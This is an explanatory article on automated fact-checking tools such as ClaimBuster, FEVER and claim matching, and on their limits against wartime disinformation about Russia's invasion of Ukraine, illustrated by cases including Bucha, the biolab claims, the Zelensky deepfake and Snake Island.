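# Automated fact-checking against wartime disinformation and state propaganda

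## Before 2022: how people and software check a claim

A fact-checker picks out a public statement, looks for evidence that bears on it, and publishes a judgement with the evidence laid out so that readers can follow the reasoning. Automated fact-checking uses software for some or all of those steps: finding the claim, gathering evidence, giving a verdict and explaining it. Researchers first developed the software mostly on election debates and encyclopedia facts. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, they and journalists applied it to a harder subject, claims about an ongoing war. Some of those claims are disinformation, meaning false or misleading content spread on purpose. Others are propaganda in the wider sense, communication meant to shape opinion for a cause, which can be true, false or a mixture.

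The main reason to automate fact-checking is to save time. According to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021), checking a single claim can take several hours or even days. A phrase that catches on spreads from news sites to blogs in about two and a half hours. The Reporters' Lab at Duke University counted 59 fact-checking outlets worldwide in May 2014 and roughly 160 by 2019, but hiring more people is unlikely to close the gap between how fast claims spread and how fast they can be checked.

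On 25 May 2023 a video appeared on Facebook under the title "1,000,000 Ukraine soldiers wiped out!" Swann (2023) checked the claim for PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, in *Claim of 1 million Ukrainian soldiers dead has no official backing*. She first found that the video itself did not contain the claim. It was a 15-minute podcast clip in which the host and Douglas Macgregor, a retired US Army colonel, discuss the war. Macgregor says that Ukraine has lost thousands of people, but neither man mentions a million. She then looked for the best available figures. Neither Russia nor Ukraine had published reliable ones, but the Washington Post had reported American and European estimates of up to 120,000 Ukrainian soldiers killed or injured. Reuters had reported leaked documents that put the two armies' combined casualties at up to 354,000, though it could not verify the documents and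 US officials thought some had been altered. A million was far above every official estimate, so she rated the claim False.

Swann judged the claim without establishing how many Ukrainian soldiers had died, because it was so far outside the range of estimates. A claim of 60,000 dead would have been much harder to judge on the same evidence.

### Finding the claim, and finding out whether someone has already checked it

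In 2014 the computer scientists Andreas Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel proposed treating a fact-check as a sequence of separate language tasks, each of which a program might learn. Guo and colleagues divide the sequence into claim detection, evidence retrieval and claim verification, and split verification into giving a verdict and writing a justification.

The first public claim-detection tool was ClaimBuster, which a team at the University of Texas at Arlington began building in December 2014. *Toward Automated Fact-Checking* (Hassan, Arslan and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team recruited 374 people, mostly students, professors and journalists, to sort candidates' sentences from US presidential debates between 1960 and 2012 into three kinds. "But I think it's time to talk about the future" contains no factual claim. "Next Tuesday is Election day" contains a factual claim that nobody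 needs checked. "He voted against the first Gulf War" is check-worthy, because the public would want to know whether it is true. The team used the sorted sentences to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. It scored each new sentence by how likely it was to be check-worthy.

Numbers are one of the best clues that a sentence is worth checking. *Detecting Check-worthy Factual Claims in Presidential Debates* (Hassan, Li and Tremayne, 2015), the team's first paper, reports numeric values in 45% of check-worthy sentences and 6% of non-factual ones. The million-soldiers claim should therefore be easy to catch, but only if the program reads the text that contains the number. At the debates, ClaimBuster used the closed captions of the television broadcast. It would have found nothing in a transcript of the podcast clip, because the figure appeared only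 in the title and caption that somebody had added to the video.

Precision is the share of a program's alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that it catches. ClaimBuster's precision on check-worthy debate sentences was 72% and its recall was 67%. It did better at ranking sentences for journalists, since about 94 of its 100 highest-scoring sentences were check-worthy. During the 2016 primary debates, the sentences that CNN's fact-checkers chose had an average ClaimBuster score of 0.43, against 0.26 for those they did not choose. The program did much worse on social media. In a sample of 1,000 political tweets, only 39 were check-worthy, and its top 100 contained 19 of them.

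Whether a claim is worth checking is also a matter of opinion. Guo and colleagues point out that the answer changes with the date and the audience, and that a program trained on journalists' past choices can inherit their blind spots. One alternative they describe is to ask only whether a claim is checkable. "I woke up at 7 am today" is not, because evidence for or against it isn't available.

Once software has found a claim, the easiest next step is to see whether a person has already checked it. Claim matching compares the new claim with a collection of checked ones so that the software can reuse an existing verdict. ClaimBuster included a matcher that looked for similarity in both wording and meaning. But matching requires a collection to search, and in 2014 fact-checks were ordinary web articles with the verdict somewhere in the prose.

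ClaimReview is a set of tags that a publisher adds to an article to identify the claim being checked, who made it, and the ruling. *A better ClaimReview to grow a global fact-check database* (Lim, 2019) traces it to a 2015 conversation between Google staff and Glenn Kessler, the Washington Post's fact-checker, who wanted Google to make fact-checks stand out in its search results. Bill Adair of the Reporters' Lab, Justin Kosslyn of Google and Dan Brickley of Schema.org, which designs standard formats for web data, developed the tags. In October 2016, Google began using them to help decide which stories in its news service to label "Fact check". The database of tagged fact-checks held about 24,000 by April 2019, even though only half of the organisations that the Reporters' Lab tracked were using the tags. By February 2021, fact-checkers in 56 countries had used them more than 100,000 times,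 according to the journalism institute Poynter (2021), and Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* gives a later total of over 200,000. Google stopped using the tags in its search results in 2025, a decision that Poynter (2025) reported had left fact-checkers puzzled.

Matching could have linked the million-soldiers claim to an earlier check. Two weeks before the claim appeared, Check Your Fact's *FACT CHECK* (2023) had examined a claim by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then running for president, that 300,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died. The two claims share nearly all their words, and if 300,000 is too high, so is a million, so the old verdict carries over. It would not carry over if the figures were reversed, because a check that refutes a million deaths leaves open whether 300,000 died. A program that measures only how similar two sentences are cannot tell these cases apart.

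Fabricated sources cause a different problem. AAP FactCheck's *Doctored news report used to push Kremlin propaganda* examines a video in which the American network ABC News seems to report a million Ukrainian dead. Somebody had altered the sound and pictures of a March 2023 segment about a charity that helps wounded soldiers get prosthetic limbs. Swann's verdict addresses the number of dead, but whether ABC reported that number is a separate claim that needs its own check.

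### Evidence, verdict and explanation

Where no earlier check exists, the software has to find evidence itself. Progress depended on having examples to learn from, and *FEVER* (Fact Extraction and VERification), by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), supplied 185,445 labelled claims, a scale the field had lacked. A team of 50 trained annotators wrote short claims based on sentences from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, then altered the claims, for instance by negating them or swapping one name for another. Annotators who had not seen the original sentence labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and marked the Wikipedia sentences that justified the label.

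FEVER checked claims only against Wikipedia. Thorne and colleagues asked annotators to set aside their own knowledge and judge strictly by what the text established. Given "Shakira is Canadian" and a page that calls her a Colombian singer, the right label was "not enough information", because a person can hold two citizenships. The researchers avoided the words "true" and "false" because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting. A FEVER verdict means that a claim agrees or disagrees with a chosen body of text.

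Their first system picked the five Wikipedia pages whose wording was closest to the claim, giving rare words more weight than common ones. It then picked five sentences from those pages in much the same way, and a classifier compared them with the claim and gave one of the three labels. The system chose the right label 50.91% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing. When the scoring also required the right evidence, the figure fell to 31.87%. The search was the main weakness. When a person supplied the correct sentences, the same classifier chose the right label about 81% of the time, and in 58% of the errors the team checked by hand, the search had found no correct evidence.

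Later systems replaced much of this machinery with a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write answers to questions. When connected to a search engine, the model sends a query, receives the text of the pages found, and writes an answer based on that text and its training. If the pages are wrong, the answer is likely to be wrong too.

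*RU22Fact* (Zeng, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a collection of claims about the war, used web-connected models of this kind to gather evidence, and the million-soldiers claim is one of its examples. The evidence recorded for it is that PolitiFact had found no official backing for the claim and that officials estimated as many as 120,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died or been injured. So the search had found Swann's article. Finding an existing fact-check is a good way to answer somebody who asks about the claim a month later, but it is a poor test of whether software could have checked the claim on the day it appeared. The program would then have had to do what Swann did with the Post and Reuters reports, including noticing that one set of figures covered both armies and came from documents of doubtful integrity.

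"Wiped out" most naturally means dead. The estimate of 120,000 covers both dead and injured, so the officials had at most 120,000 deaths in mind. A million is more than that, so the claim is labelled "refuted". Guo and colleagues prefer that word to "false" for such systems because the software often doesn't assess the evidence itself.

Scoring verdicts takes one more measure, since accuracy alone can flatter a system when most claims carry the same label. Suppose a test of 100 claims. According to the ground truth, which is the set of labels treated as correct, 70 are supported, 20 are refuted and 10 lack enough information. A program goes through them with these results:

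| Verdict | Claims that carry it | Times the program gave it | Times it was right | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 70 | 80 | 65 | 81% | 93% | 87 |
| Refuted | 20 | 16 | 12 | 75% | 60% | 67 |
| Not enough information | 10 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 20% | 29 |

F1 combines precision and recall: multiply them, double the result, and divide by their sum. It is low if either one is low. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the labels, so the ten awkward claims count as much as the seventy easy ones. The program's accuracy is 79%, but its macro F1 is 61 out of 100. A program that answered "supported" every time would reach 70% accuracy and a macro F1 of 27. In FEVER, the evidence search had a precision of 10.79% and a recall of 45.89%, which gave an F1 of 17.47, closer to the lower figure. Precision was bound to be low because the system returned five sentences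 for a claim that usually needed one.

Researchers turned to automating the explanation last. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) presented *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* as the first study of how to do this. They trained a single system to give the verdict and write the justification, and found that learning the two tasks together improved both the verdicts and the explanations. In the million-soldiers entry, the explanation that serves as a model is two sentences from the summary at the top of Swann's article, which give the officials' estimate and state that there is no basis for a million. A program that learns to write sentences like these may still reach its verdict in some other way. Guo and colleagues therefore distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the way the program reached its verdict.

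### Claims about war, checked by hand

This software had little to do with war. People began checking war claims separately, by reading and watching reports themselves. In March 2014, as Russia was taking Crimea from Ukraine, lecturers, students and graduates of the journalism school at Kyiv-Mohyla Academy founded the website StopFake. It published debunks (articles showing a specific claim to be false or misleading) of reports about Ukraine, many of them from Russian media. In 2015, the European Union set up its own team, the East StratCom Task Force, inside its diplomatic service. The team's EUvsDisinfo database pairs a summary of each pro-Kremlin claim with a rebuttal.

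Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 best shows what these people were dealing with. A missile destroyed the plane over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. The international investigators concluded that the missile was a Russian weapon, fired from territory controlled by pro-Russian separatists. Russian officials and media gave many other explanations. Four days after the crash, the defence ministry in Moscow told reporters that a Ukrainian fighter jet had been flying close to the airliner, and also that Ukraine had missile batteries in the area. In 2015 the Russian state company that makes the missile system said the missile had come from a village that it claimed Ukraine held. A jet and a ground-launched missile cannot both have brought down the aircraft. Bellingcat (2019), a group that investigates using photographs, satellite images and other public material, describes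 the Kremlin's theories from the first week as self-contradictory. The theories still found an audience. Good Authority's *Who spread disinformation about the MH17 crash* maps the accounts that shared one another's tweets about the crash. The accounts form two opposing clusters, one that accepts the investigators' findings and one where the most popular accounts blame Ukraine or the West.

*The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model* (Paul and Matthews, 2016), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, offers an influential explanation of why propagandists put out stories that contradict each other. Paul and Matthews identify four features of Russian messaging since about 2008. It comes in high volume through many channels; it is fast, continuous and repetitive; it has no commitment to the truth, though it often contains a good deal of it; and it has no commitment to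 consistency. They argue from experiments in psychology that propagandists can gain even when they ignore the conventional advice to be credible and consistent.

Volume helps propaganda because people find a message more persuasive when it reaches them from several sources, especially if the sources give different arguments for the same conclusion. Speed helps because first impressions last. Repetition helps through the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more believable because they have encountered it before. People also tend to forget where they heard a claim sooner than they forget the claim, so they can later remember a story as fact even though they distrusted its source.

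The hard part of the argument is explaining why contradictory stories don't discredit their source. Paul and Matthews suggest that viewers who notice a change of story may assume that the source has learned something new, and that different accounts on different channels can pass for the differing views of different journalists. Making people believe any one account may also never have been the aim. RAND's *Beyond the Headlines* (2016), a summary of a talk by Paul, compares the explanations for MH17 to chaff, the strips of metal that an aircraft releases to confuse radar. People who conclude that all sources lie will discount the honest ones too.

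The account is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The experiments concern persuasion in general, and several tested advertising, courtroom testimony or consumer reviews. Paul and Matthews did not measure how Russian messages affected the people who received them. They concede that inconsistency weakens a message when people scrutinise what a single source has told them. They are also unsure about the cumulative effect of contradictions by one prominent person, such as Vladimir Putin, who denied that the unmarked troops in Crimea were Russian soldiers and later admitted it.

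The practical consequences for fact-checkers hold whether or not the psychology does. Inventing an explanation takes less time than testing one, and debunking the fighter jet theory leaves the other theories about MH17 untouched. But propagandists also reused old stories, which suited automation. In January 2016 the EU team's weekly review reported that several debunked stories had resurfaced, including claims that Poland's president was demanding territory back from Ukraine and that Islamic State fighters were joining the Ukrainian side. Claim matching can easily handle a falsehood that returns in the same form, but it is little help when the falsehoods are new each day.

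### What the software took for granted

By 2021 researchers had working versions of every step, and nearly all of them relied on a settled record. Guo and colleagues observe that most approaches implicitly assume a trusted source, such as an encyclopedia, and treat a claim as true if it coheres with that source. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), which covers the same steps, still has evidence documents "assumed to be factual". Even Wikipedia could be inconsistent, and FEVER's system found pages that ranked Pakistan's economy both 41st and 42nd in the world. FEVER's claims were also simple to check, since 87% of them need only a single Wikipedia page, according to a finding that *CFEVER* (2024) cites. Nobody could have written an equivalent page on Ukrainian losses in May 2023, because neither army was publishing reliable figures.

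The training material was also mostly in English. Of the thirteen claim-detection datasets that Guo and colleagues tabulate, seven are in English alone, one is in Danish, and the rest combine English with other languages. None is listed as Russian or Ukrainian. Zeng and colleagues report that a model trained on X-Fact, a multilingual dataset from 2021, reached an average F1 of 39 on claims resembling its training data, but about 16 on claims from unfamiliar sources or in languages it had not trained on.

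Finally, hardly anyone had tested the systems against an opponent. The closest attempt was FEVER 2.0, a 2019 contest to write claims that would fool existing programs. Contestants could word their claims however they liked, but they could not alter Wikipedia, which the programs searched for evidence.

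## 2022: what was false, misleading or unverifiable in the first months of the invasion

False videos of the invasion were circulating on the day it began, 24 February 2022. The Spanish fact-checker Maldita.es responded by opening UkraineFacts, a shared database in which more than 100 organisations from 88 countries eventually logged over 3,000 examples of disinformation, according to Maldita.es' *Four years of war and disinformation in Ukraine* (2026).

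Sánchez-del-Vas and Tuñón-Navarro (2025), in *Beyond the Battlefield*, collected 297 falsehoods that eight fact-checkers in Spain, Germany, Britain and Poland had debunked in March 2022 or March 2023. Of these, 256 (86%) were from March 2022. The most common kinds were real material in a false context and outright fabrication, though fabrication was well ahead in Poland. The counts depend on what the fact-checkers chose to look at, so part of the drop by 2023 may be because they paid less attention to the war.

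### Old footage and invented events

On the first day of the invasion, Facebook users shared a video of military planes flying in formation as footage of the attack. Full Fact's *Ukraine disinformation* explains that it showed a rehearsal for a military parade in May 2020. Software of the kind described in the last section would have gone wrong at the first step, identifying the claim. The false claim was that this video showed Russian planes over Ukraine, but the software would have searched only for text on the caption's subject. It would have found plenty of support, because Russian planes really were flying over Ukraine.

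People catch recycled footage with a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture. Axios' *Ukraine misinformation spreads as users share videos out of context* (2022) describes an image of a May 2021 air strike on Gaza that was passed off as Afghanistan that summer and later as Ukraine. Euronews (2022) pointed out that videos of the explosions in Tianjin in 2015 and Beirut in 2020, both presented as attacks on Ukraine, reappear whenever there is a new explosion. Once someone has established where and when a picture was taken, that finding can be used to check every later caption. Claim matching should therefore work well on recycled footage if it compares pictures, but poorly if it compares captions.

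A reverse search is less useful when the footage has no older copy, as with a clip newly recorded from a video game. Such clips helped spread the legend of the Ghost of Kyiv, a Ukrainian fighter pilot who had supposedly shot down six Russian planes on the first day of the war. Ukraine's official Twitter account promoted the story with a video that included game footage and suggested the pilot's total might have reached ten by 26 February. In March, Facebook users identified the Ghost as Oleksandr Oksanchenko, a real colonel who had died in combat over Kyiv.

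An invented event is hard to check because there is usually nothing to find, and nobody had published a page stating that the "Ghost of Kyiv" did not exist. PolitiFact's *Deceased Ukrainian fighter pilot Col. Oleksandr Oksanchenko was the "Ghost of Kyiv"* reports that its checkers asked Zelensky's office, got no reply, found nothing conclusive linking the colonel to the legend, and rated the claim False. Under the rules of FEVER, the Wikipedia-based dataset, the same findings would have been labelled "not enough information". PolitiFact in effect put the burden of proof on whoever made the claim, and its rating proved right. At the end of April the Ukrainian air force wrote on Facebook that the Ghost was "a superhero-legend" created by Ukrainians, ending a rumour that the authorities themselves had fuelled, according to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald.

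Some false claims are easier to refute because they contradict something people can observe. When rumours spread in the first hours that Ukraine's leaders had fled, Zelensky filmed himself with his staff on a Kyiv street. The Ghost of Kyiv legend was harder to refute because it grew out of a number that nobody could check. Ukraine's military announced on 24 February that it had shot down at least six planes and two helicopters, and Russia denied it.

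### Denying what happened in Bucha

Russian troops left Bucha, a town outside Kyiv, around 30 March. Over the following days, images appeared showing dead civilians in its streets, some with their hands tied. On 3 April, the Russian defence ministry denied responsibility and suggested that somebody had put the bodies there after its soldiers withdrew. Pro-Russian accounts also claimed that the dead were actors, citing a video filmed from a moving car in which one corpse appeared to move its hand and another to stand up after the car had passed.

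The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle examined the video in *Atrocities in Bucha not 'staged'* (2022). Its team matched buildings in the video with Google Street View pictures from 2015, which placed the scene on Yablunska Street. They also found a sharper copy, in which the moving "hand" was a raindrop sliding up the windscreen. Dirk Labudde, a professor of digital forensics, checked the footage frame by frame and detected no movement by the person. The corpse that seemed to stand up was visible only in the car's wing mirror, whose curved glass distorted its shape as the camera turned.

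That dealt with the video but did not show when the bodies had arrived. The New York Times used satellite photographs to establish this, in an analysis that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Satellite images show bodies lay in Bucha for weeks despite Russian claims* (2022). Bodies were in the street on 19 March, and some on 11 March, while Russian forces held the town. The bodies lay in the same positions as in a video from 2 April. The news agency AFP then compared the satellite pictures with those its own team had taken in Bucha and reached the same result, The Moscow Times (2022) reported.

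Denials make it hard to weigh the evidence. A program searching the web on 3 April would have found journalists' reports from the scene, but also contrary statements from a defence ministry, a foreign ministry and an embassy, and before long "fact-checks" from War on Fakes, a propaganda site posing as a fact-checker. A system that assumes its sources are trustworthy has no good way to choose between them. Dated satellite photographs settled the matter, but they were not in any text collection until the Times wrote about them.

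Fact-checkers often showed that supposed war photographs were old, and some deniers made the same claim about genuine ones. *War in Ukraine*, from the EU-funded European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), lists a check from 8 March of a photograph of a wounded woman. People online had said it showed a gas explosion in 2018, but AFP found that it showed a woman wounded in Ukraine in 2022. A program trained on hundreds of debunks in which dramatic war photographs turned out to be old would have been more likely to rate the false claim as true.

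### The laboratories

On 11 March 2022, Russia's ambassador told the UN Security Council that Ukraine ran a network of at least 30 biological laboratories that did dangerous experiments with American support. He also alleged that Kyiv was hurriedly removing traces of a military biological programme.

Part of the story was true, since the United States had openly worked with Ukrainian laboratories for years to secure dangerous pathogens and watch for outbreaks. The Russian defence ministry's evidence for its claim of a biological weapons programme included papers about the migration of ducks and bats. PolitiFact, in a check republished by Poynter (2022), objected that tracking how a virus might cross a border also helps protect public health.

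"The US funds biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine" is hard to give a verdict on because it contains at least two claims, and a search finds excellent evidence for one of them, the funding. A program that gives the whole sentence a single label can easily choose "supported" because of pages confirming the funding. A program that splits the sentence can label the funding "supported" but still has to judge the claim about weapons. UN News reported in *Amid fresh Russian claims, no trace of secret bioweapons programme* that the UN's disarmament office was not aware of any such programme, but the office also had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate one, so its statement, read strictly, does not refute the claim.

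Checkers still had good grounds for rejecting the claim. Russia was making a serious accusation with evidence it had chosen itself, and that evidence pointed to ordinary public health work. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids work on biological agents except for peaceful purposes, so the central question is what the work is for, and documents about taking samples don't answer it. The convention also gives a government with suspicions several ways to pursue them, including a meeting of member states, and the UN official who briefed the Council encouraged members to use these procedures. By then the Russian ambassador had made further allegations, including that children in Luhansk had found counterfeit banknotes infected with tuberculosis in 2020, which the American delegate said sounded like "a bad spy novel".

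### Storylines with little in them to refute

Vladimir Putin said he was sending troops to "demilitarise and denazify" Ukraine. A claim detector would probably skip this sentence because it states an aim and contains no number, date or event. Fact-checkers could test particular statements that served the narrative, and many did. Zelensky is Jewish and lost relatives in the Holocaust. Hundreds of historians signed a statement saying that Ukraine, like other countries, has far-right extremists, but that this did not justify an invasion. No evidence could refute "denazification", however, because the word can mean whatever the speaker needs. A related claim, common in May and June 2022, was that Ukraine would have attacked first if Russia had not. It could not be checked either, because it concerns something that never happened.

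*Happenstance* (Hanley, Kumar and Durumeric, 2022) measured how often such storylines appeared in 2,683 English-language articles about Ukraine that ten pro-Russian sites published between January and early April. The researchers used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings had similar lists. A program then grouped sentences with similar lists into 1,056 topics. Joe Biden was the most common topic, appearing in 204 articles, followed closely by biological laboratories in 200, while demilitarisation and denazification appeared in 96. When the researchers checked 25 of the topics, 98.9% of the sentences belonged in their assigned topic. However, the program left about a third of all sentences ungrouped, so these figures leave out one-off claims.

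They then compared the topics with comments on Reddit, a discussion site. On its Russia forum, 39.6% of about 101,000 comments were close in meaning to one of the topics, against 8.86% on the general politics forum. These percentages measure how much of the discussion was about the topics. They don't show how many commenters had absorbed propaganda, because the method can't distinguish agreement from ridicule and some of the topics, such as peace talks, were ordinary news.

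Other governments' media also spread these storylines. *A Special Operation* (2022), which compares Western, Russian and Chinese coverage, found that Chinese outlets repeated the story about American-funded weapons laboratories and called the war a "conflict" or a "crisis". Such wording favours one side without making a claim that a fact-checker could mark false, which is one reason researchers later trained classifiers to recognise propaganda instead of testing its claims.

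### The forged surrender

Ukraine's government had warned that Russia might fake a video of Zelensky surrendering. On 16 March, a deepfake appeared in which he told Ukrainians to lay down their arms. A deepfake is a video in which software makes a real person seem to do or say something they never did. Hackers put the fake message on the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24 and on a news website.

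Almost nobody needed software to recognize the deepfake of Zelensky, because the head was too large for the body and sat badly on the neck. Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022) recommended checking the source as a more reliable test than looking for flaws. The video had never appeared on Zelensky's own pages or the government's, where he posted all his addresses. Zelensky answered with a new video the same day, and Meta removed the fake from Facebook. John Scott-Railton, who studies disinformation at the Citizen Lab in Toronto, warned in Fortune (2022) that later deepfakes might be better made.

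Normally the best way to check whether a president has ordered a surrender is to find a recording of him doing it, but a deepfake falsifies that recording. The next best way is to see whether an established broadcaster has reported it, and the hackers had planted the false report with one.

Boháček and Farid (2022), in *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes*, ran the winner of a large public deepfake detection contest on the surrender video, and it scored 1.7%. They built their own detector around the way Zelensky moves. They took ten-second clips from more than eight hours of genuine footage and tracked 32 features in each: 20 of the face and head, such as a raised eyebrow or the width of the mouth, and 12 positions of the shoulders, elbows and wrists. For each clip, they calculated how strongly each of the 496 possible pairs of features moved together. Zelensky's nods, for example,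 go with particular hand movements. A classifier trained only on genuine clips then flagged any clip that did not fit the pattern. It caught every clip of the surrender video, compared with 84% using the face alone and 33% using gestures alone.

The result is impressive but narrow. The test included only one real propaganda deepfake, a minute long, and the method needs hours of footage of each person it protects. It accepted 97.1% of genuine clips, but this probably overestimates its accuracy, because neighbouring clips overlapped by five seconds and the researchers split them at random between training and testing. Even at that rate, a genuine ten-minute address, cut into sixty clips, would trigger about two false alarms.

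People raised false alarms even without software. Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, read 4,869 tweets about deepfakes and the war from the first seven months of 2022. Much of the misinformation they found came from people calling real videos fake. Some users believed that world leaders had died and been replaced by deepfakes. Because the study covered only tweets containing the word "deepfake", it can't show how common such beliefs were. The researchers suggest that warnings like Ukraine's, which helped in March, may also have made people doubt genuine footage.

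### Claims nobody could settle yet

On the first day of the war a Russian warship ordered the 13 guards on Snake Island, a small Ukrainian island in the Black Sea, to surrender. One of them told it to go fuck itself. Ukrainian and American defence officials confirmed to the broadcaster NPR that the recording was genuine. Zelensky then announced that the guards had died heroically. Russia's defence ministry said that 82 Ukrainian servicemen on the island had laid down their weapons.

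These claims were contested, meaning that the warring sides disagreed and independent evidence had not settled the matter. The attack had destroyed the island's communications. Russian state television showed what it said were the soldiers alive in custody, but Euronews (2022) noted that nobody could independently verify the footage. Russia had an obvious motive to invent a surrender, and hackers linked to Russia were posting fake footage of Ukrainian soldiers giving up. But Russia's account of who was alive turned out to be closer to the truth. The table follows the claim that the 13 guards had died and gives the verdict that the available evidence would have justified.

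| Date in 2022 | What was known | Verdict on "the guards are dead" |
|---|---|---|
| 24 to 25 February | Zelensky said they had died; Russia said the garrison had surrendered | Not enough information |
| 26 February | Ukraine's border service said it had received hope that all were alive | Not enough information |
| 28 February | Ukraine's navy confirmed that they were alive | Refuted |

The navy's statement was convincing because it contradicted a story that had helped Ukraine. Until then, every available account came from a party with an interest in the answer, so counting the accounts could not have shown what happened. On 25 February, a program that judged claims by how many pages supported them would probably have accepted the heroic version, which news outlets around the world were repeating. Many of those pages stayed online after the correction.

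PolitiFact's *Ukrainian soldiers believed to be alive, details of their captivity unclear* listed what was known separately from what was not, and put how the Snake Island defenders were captured among the unknowns. Russia called it a voluntary surrender. According to the BBC's *Snake Island*, the Ukrainian navy said the defenders had twice repelled attacks and stopped when they ran out of ammunition. The two accounts may differ less about what happened than about what "voluntary" means, and more evidence would not have resolved a disagreement about the word.

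Claims about who controls territory can become false when the front moves. "Russia holds Snake Island" was correct from late February until 30 June, when Russian troops left after a series of Ukrainian attacks. Moscow called the withdrawal a "gesture of goodwill". Ukraine then accused Russia of bombing the island it had just left, a claim that had no independent confirmation when PolitiFact examined it. A verdict on a war claim can therefore go out of date because new evidence shows it was always wrong, as with the guards, or because the facts changed. Software needs the date of the claim and of each piece of evidence to tell these cases apart, and it can't learn to do this from a FEVER claim about a singer's nationality.

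The question of who fired a missile often takes the longest to answer, since the answer may depend on fragments, flight paths or intelligence that governments keep secret. When an explosion killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów on 15 November 2022, the first reports blamed a Russian missile. *Fact-checking in war* (Magallón-Rosa, Fernández-Castrillo and Garriga, 2023) recounts that Warsaw and Washington later cleared Russia. Casualty claims may stay unresolved much longer, since few are as far outside the estimates as the claim of a million dead soldiers.

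A fact-checker who picks a side early to avoid a verdict of "not enough information" has a good chance of presenting one army's claims as findings. Some readers will still see that verdict as a failure to do the job.

### Russia's law against "fakes"

Inside Russia the state decided which claims about the war were false. On 24 February the media regulator, Roskomnadzor, told news organisations to use only official Russian sources on the "special operation" or face blocked websites and fines of up to five million roubles, according to the EU's asylum agency, the EUAA (2022). On 4 March parliament passed, and Putin signed, a new article 207.3 of the criminal code. Richter (2022), in *Criminal liability for "false reports" and "harmful calls" expanded*, summarises the offence as publicly spreading "knowingly false information" about the use of Russia's armed forces. Penalties range from a fine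 of about 6,000 euros to 15 years in prison. Another new article punishes "discrediting" the army. Roskomnadzor also blocked Facebook and Twitter in March.

On paper, a prosecutor has to show that the speaker knew the information was false. In one of the first cases, opened by 16 March, investigators treated as false the blogger Veronika Belotserkovskaya's Instagram posts about the army destroying cities and killing civilians, according to RFE/RL's *New Russian Law On 'False Information' About Army Being Used Against Activists*. Independent UN human rights experts said the law put the country under a "total information blackout" on the war, according to Global Issues' *UN rights experts raise alarm over Russia's 'choking' media clampdown at home* (2022). The Russian monitoring group OVD-Info has counted at least 285 people prosecuted over "fakes", in figures published by the magazine DOSH.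 *Four Years into the Full-Scale War* (2026), by the human rights organisation Memorial, includes all politically motivated charges connected with the war and counts at least 4,029 people prosecuted, with no recorded acquittals.

The law made a large body of evidence unreliable for automated fact-checking. A claim is normally more credible when several outlets report it, because they may have confirmed it independently. After March 2022, a dozen news sites inside Russia could agree on an event simply because they all had to use the defence ministry's account. Their silence was equally uninformative, since an editor could go to prison for reporting a massacre. Journalists who had moved abroad kept publishing in Russian, but a program that ranks evidence by volume would still have favoured Moscow's version whenever it searched in Russian.

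Much of the Russian-language conversation moved to Telegram, a messaging app with public channels and little moderation. *Partial Mobilization* (2023) tracks 732 channels, whose output rose from about 6,500 messages a day before the invasion to nearly 27,500. Telegram's share of Russian media sites' links to other websites also rose, from 4% to nearly 10.5%, and stayed above 6% until the measurements ended in September.

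*Evolution of wartime discourse on Telegram* (Makhortykh, Kulichkina and Maikovska, 2025) draws on 537,342 posts by Ukrainian ministers, members of parliament and parties, and 1,450,158 by their Russian counterparts. After the invasion the Ukrainians posted more than three times as much as before and the Russians more than seven times as much, but many of the posts were not about the war. The Ukrainians wrote mainly about it at first, and less as it went on. The Russians largely avoided it and wrote about other things, such as crises in the West. A fact-checker reading these posts would often have found no claim about the war to check. The analysis covers only text, which excludes about 44% of the Russian posts, so the politicians may have shown more of the war than they wrote about.

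## 2022 to 2025: the tools fact-checkers used and how far their checks travelled

The UkraineFacts database began as a spreadsheet. Maldita.es sent it to a mailing list of the International Fact-Checking Network, which certifies organisations that follow its code of principles, and invited members to add claims they had debunked (Poynter, 2022). Within three days it held over 300 entries from 35 countries (Maldita.es, *#UkraineFacts*, 2022). After three months, 85 organisations in 54 countries had contributed nearly 4,000 reports, according to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *從一張試算表開始* ("Starting from a spreadsheet").

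The database saves work because the same falsehood turns up in many countries. Clara Jiménez Cruz, who runs Maldita.es, told the Reuters Institute in March 2022 that false claims about COVID-19 had usually taken about a month to spread from one country to another, while claims about the war took about 48 hours. Some circulated in 17 countries on the same day. The same claims soon came back so often that her team wrote its own matching software instead of relying on journalists' memories.

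Language was a harder problem. Fact-checkers entered their article titles in English, whatever language the articles were in, and Jiménez Cruz said the project needed to get better at handling claims circulating in Russian and Ukrainian. She also called the spreadsheet an emergency solution. The entries didn't follow common categories, and the organisations had yet to agree on who owned the data.

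Fact-checkers still duplicated a lot of work. Singh, Bontcheva and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Analysis of Engagement, Themes, and Causality of Ukraine-Related Debunks and Disinformation*, collected 454 debunks from February to April 2022 and used a multilingual language model to compare the claims. About 18% closely resembled a claim that another organisation had already debunked. Some of this repetition is useful, since a German reader needs an article in German and a second check can catch a mistake in the first. But a second team that knows about the first article doesn't have to start from nothing.

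Google's Fact Check Explorer is a search engine for published fact-checks. Olena Churanova, an editor at StopFake, recommends it partly because users can search by picture as well as by text, which helps when propagandists attach one photograph to several different stories. StopFake also has a Telegram bot that looks up whether its editors have already checked a claim.

### A chatbot with people behind it

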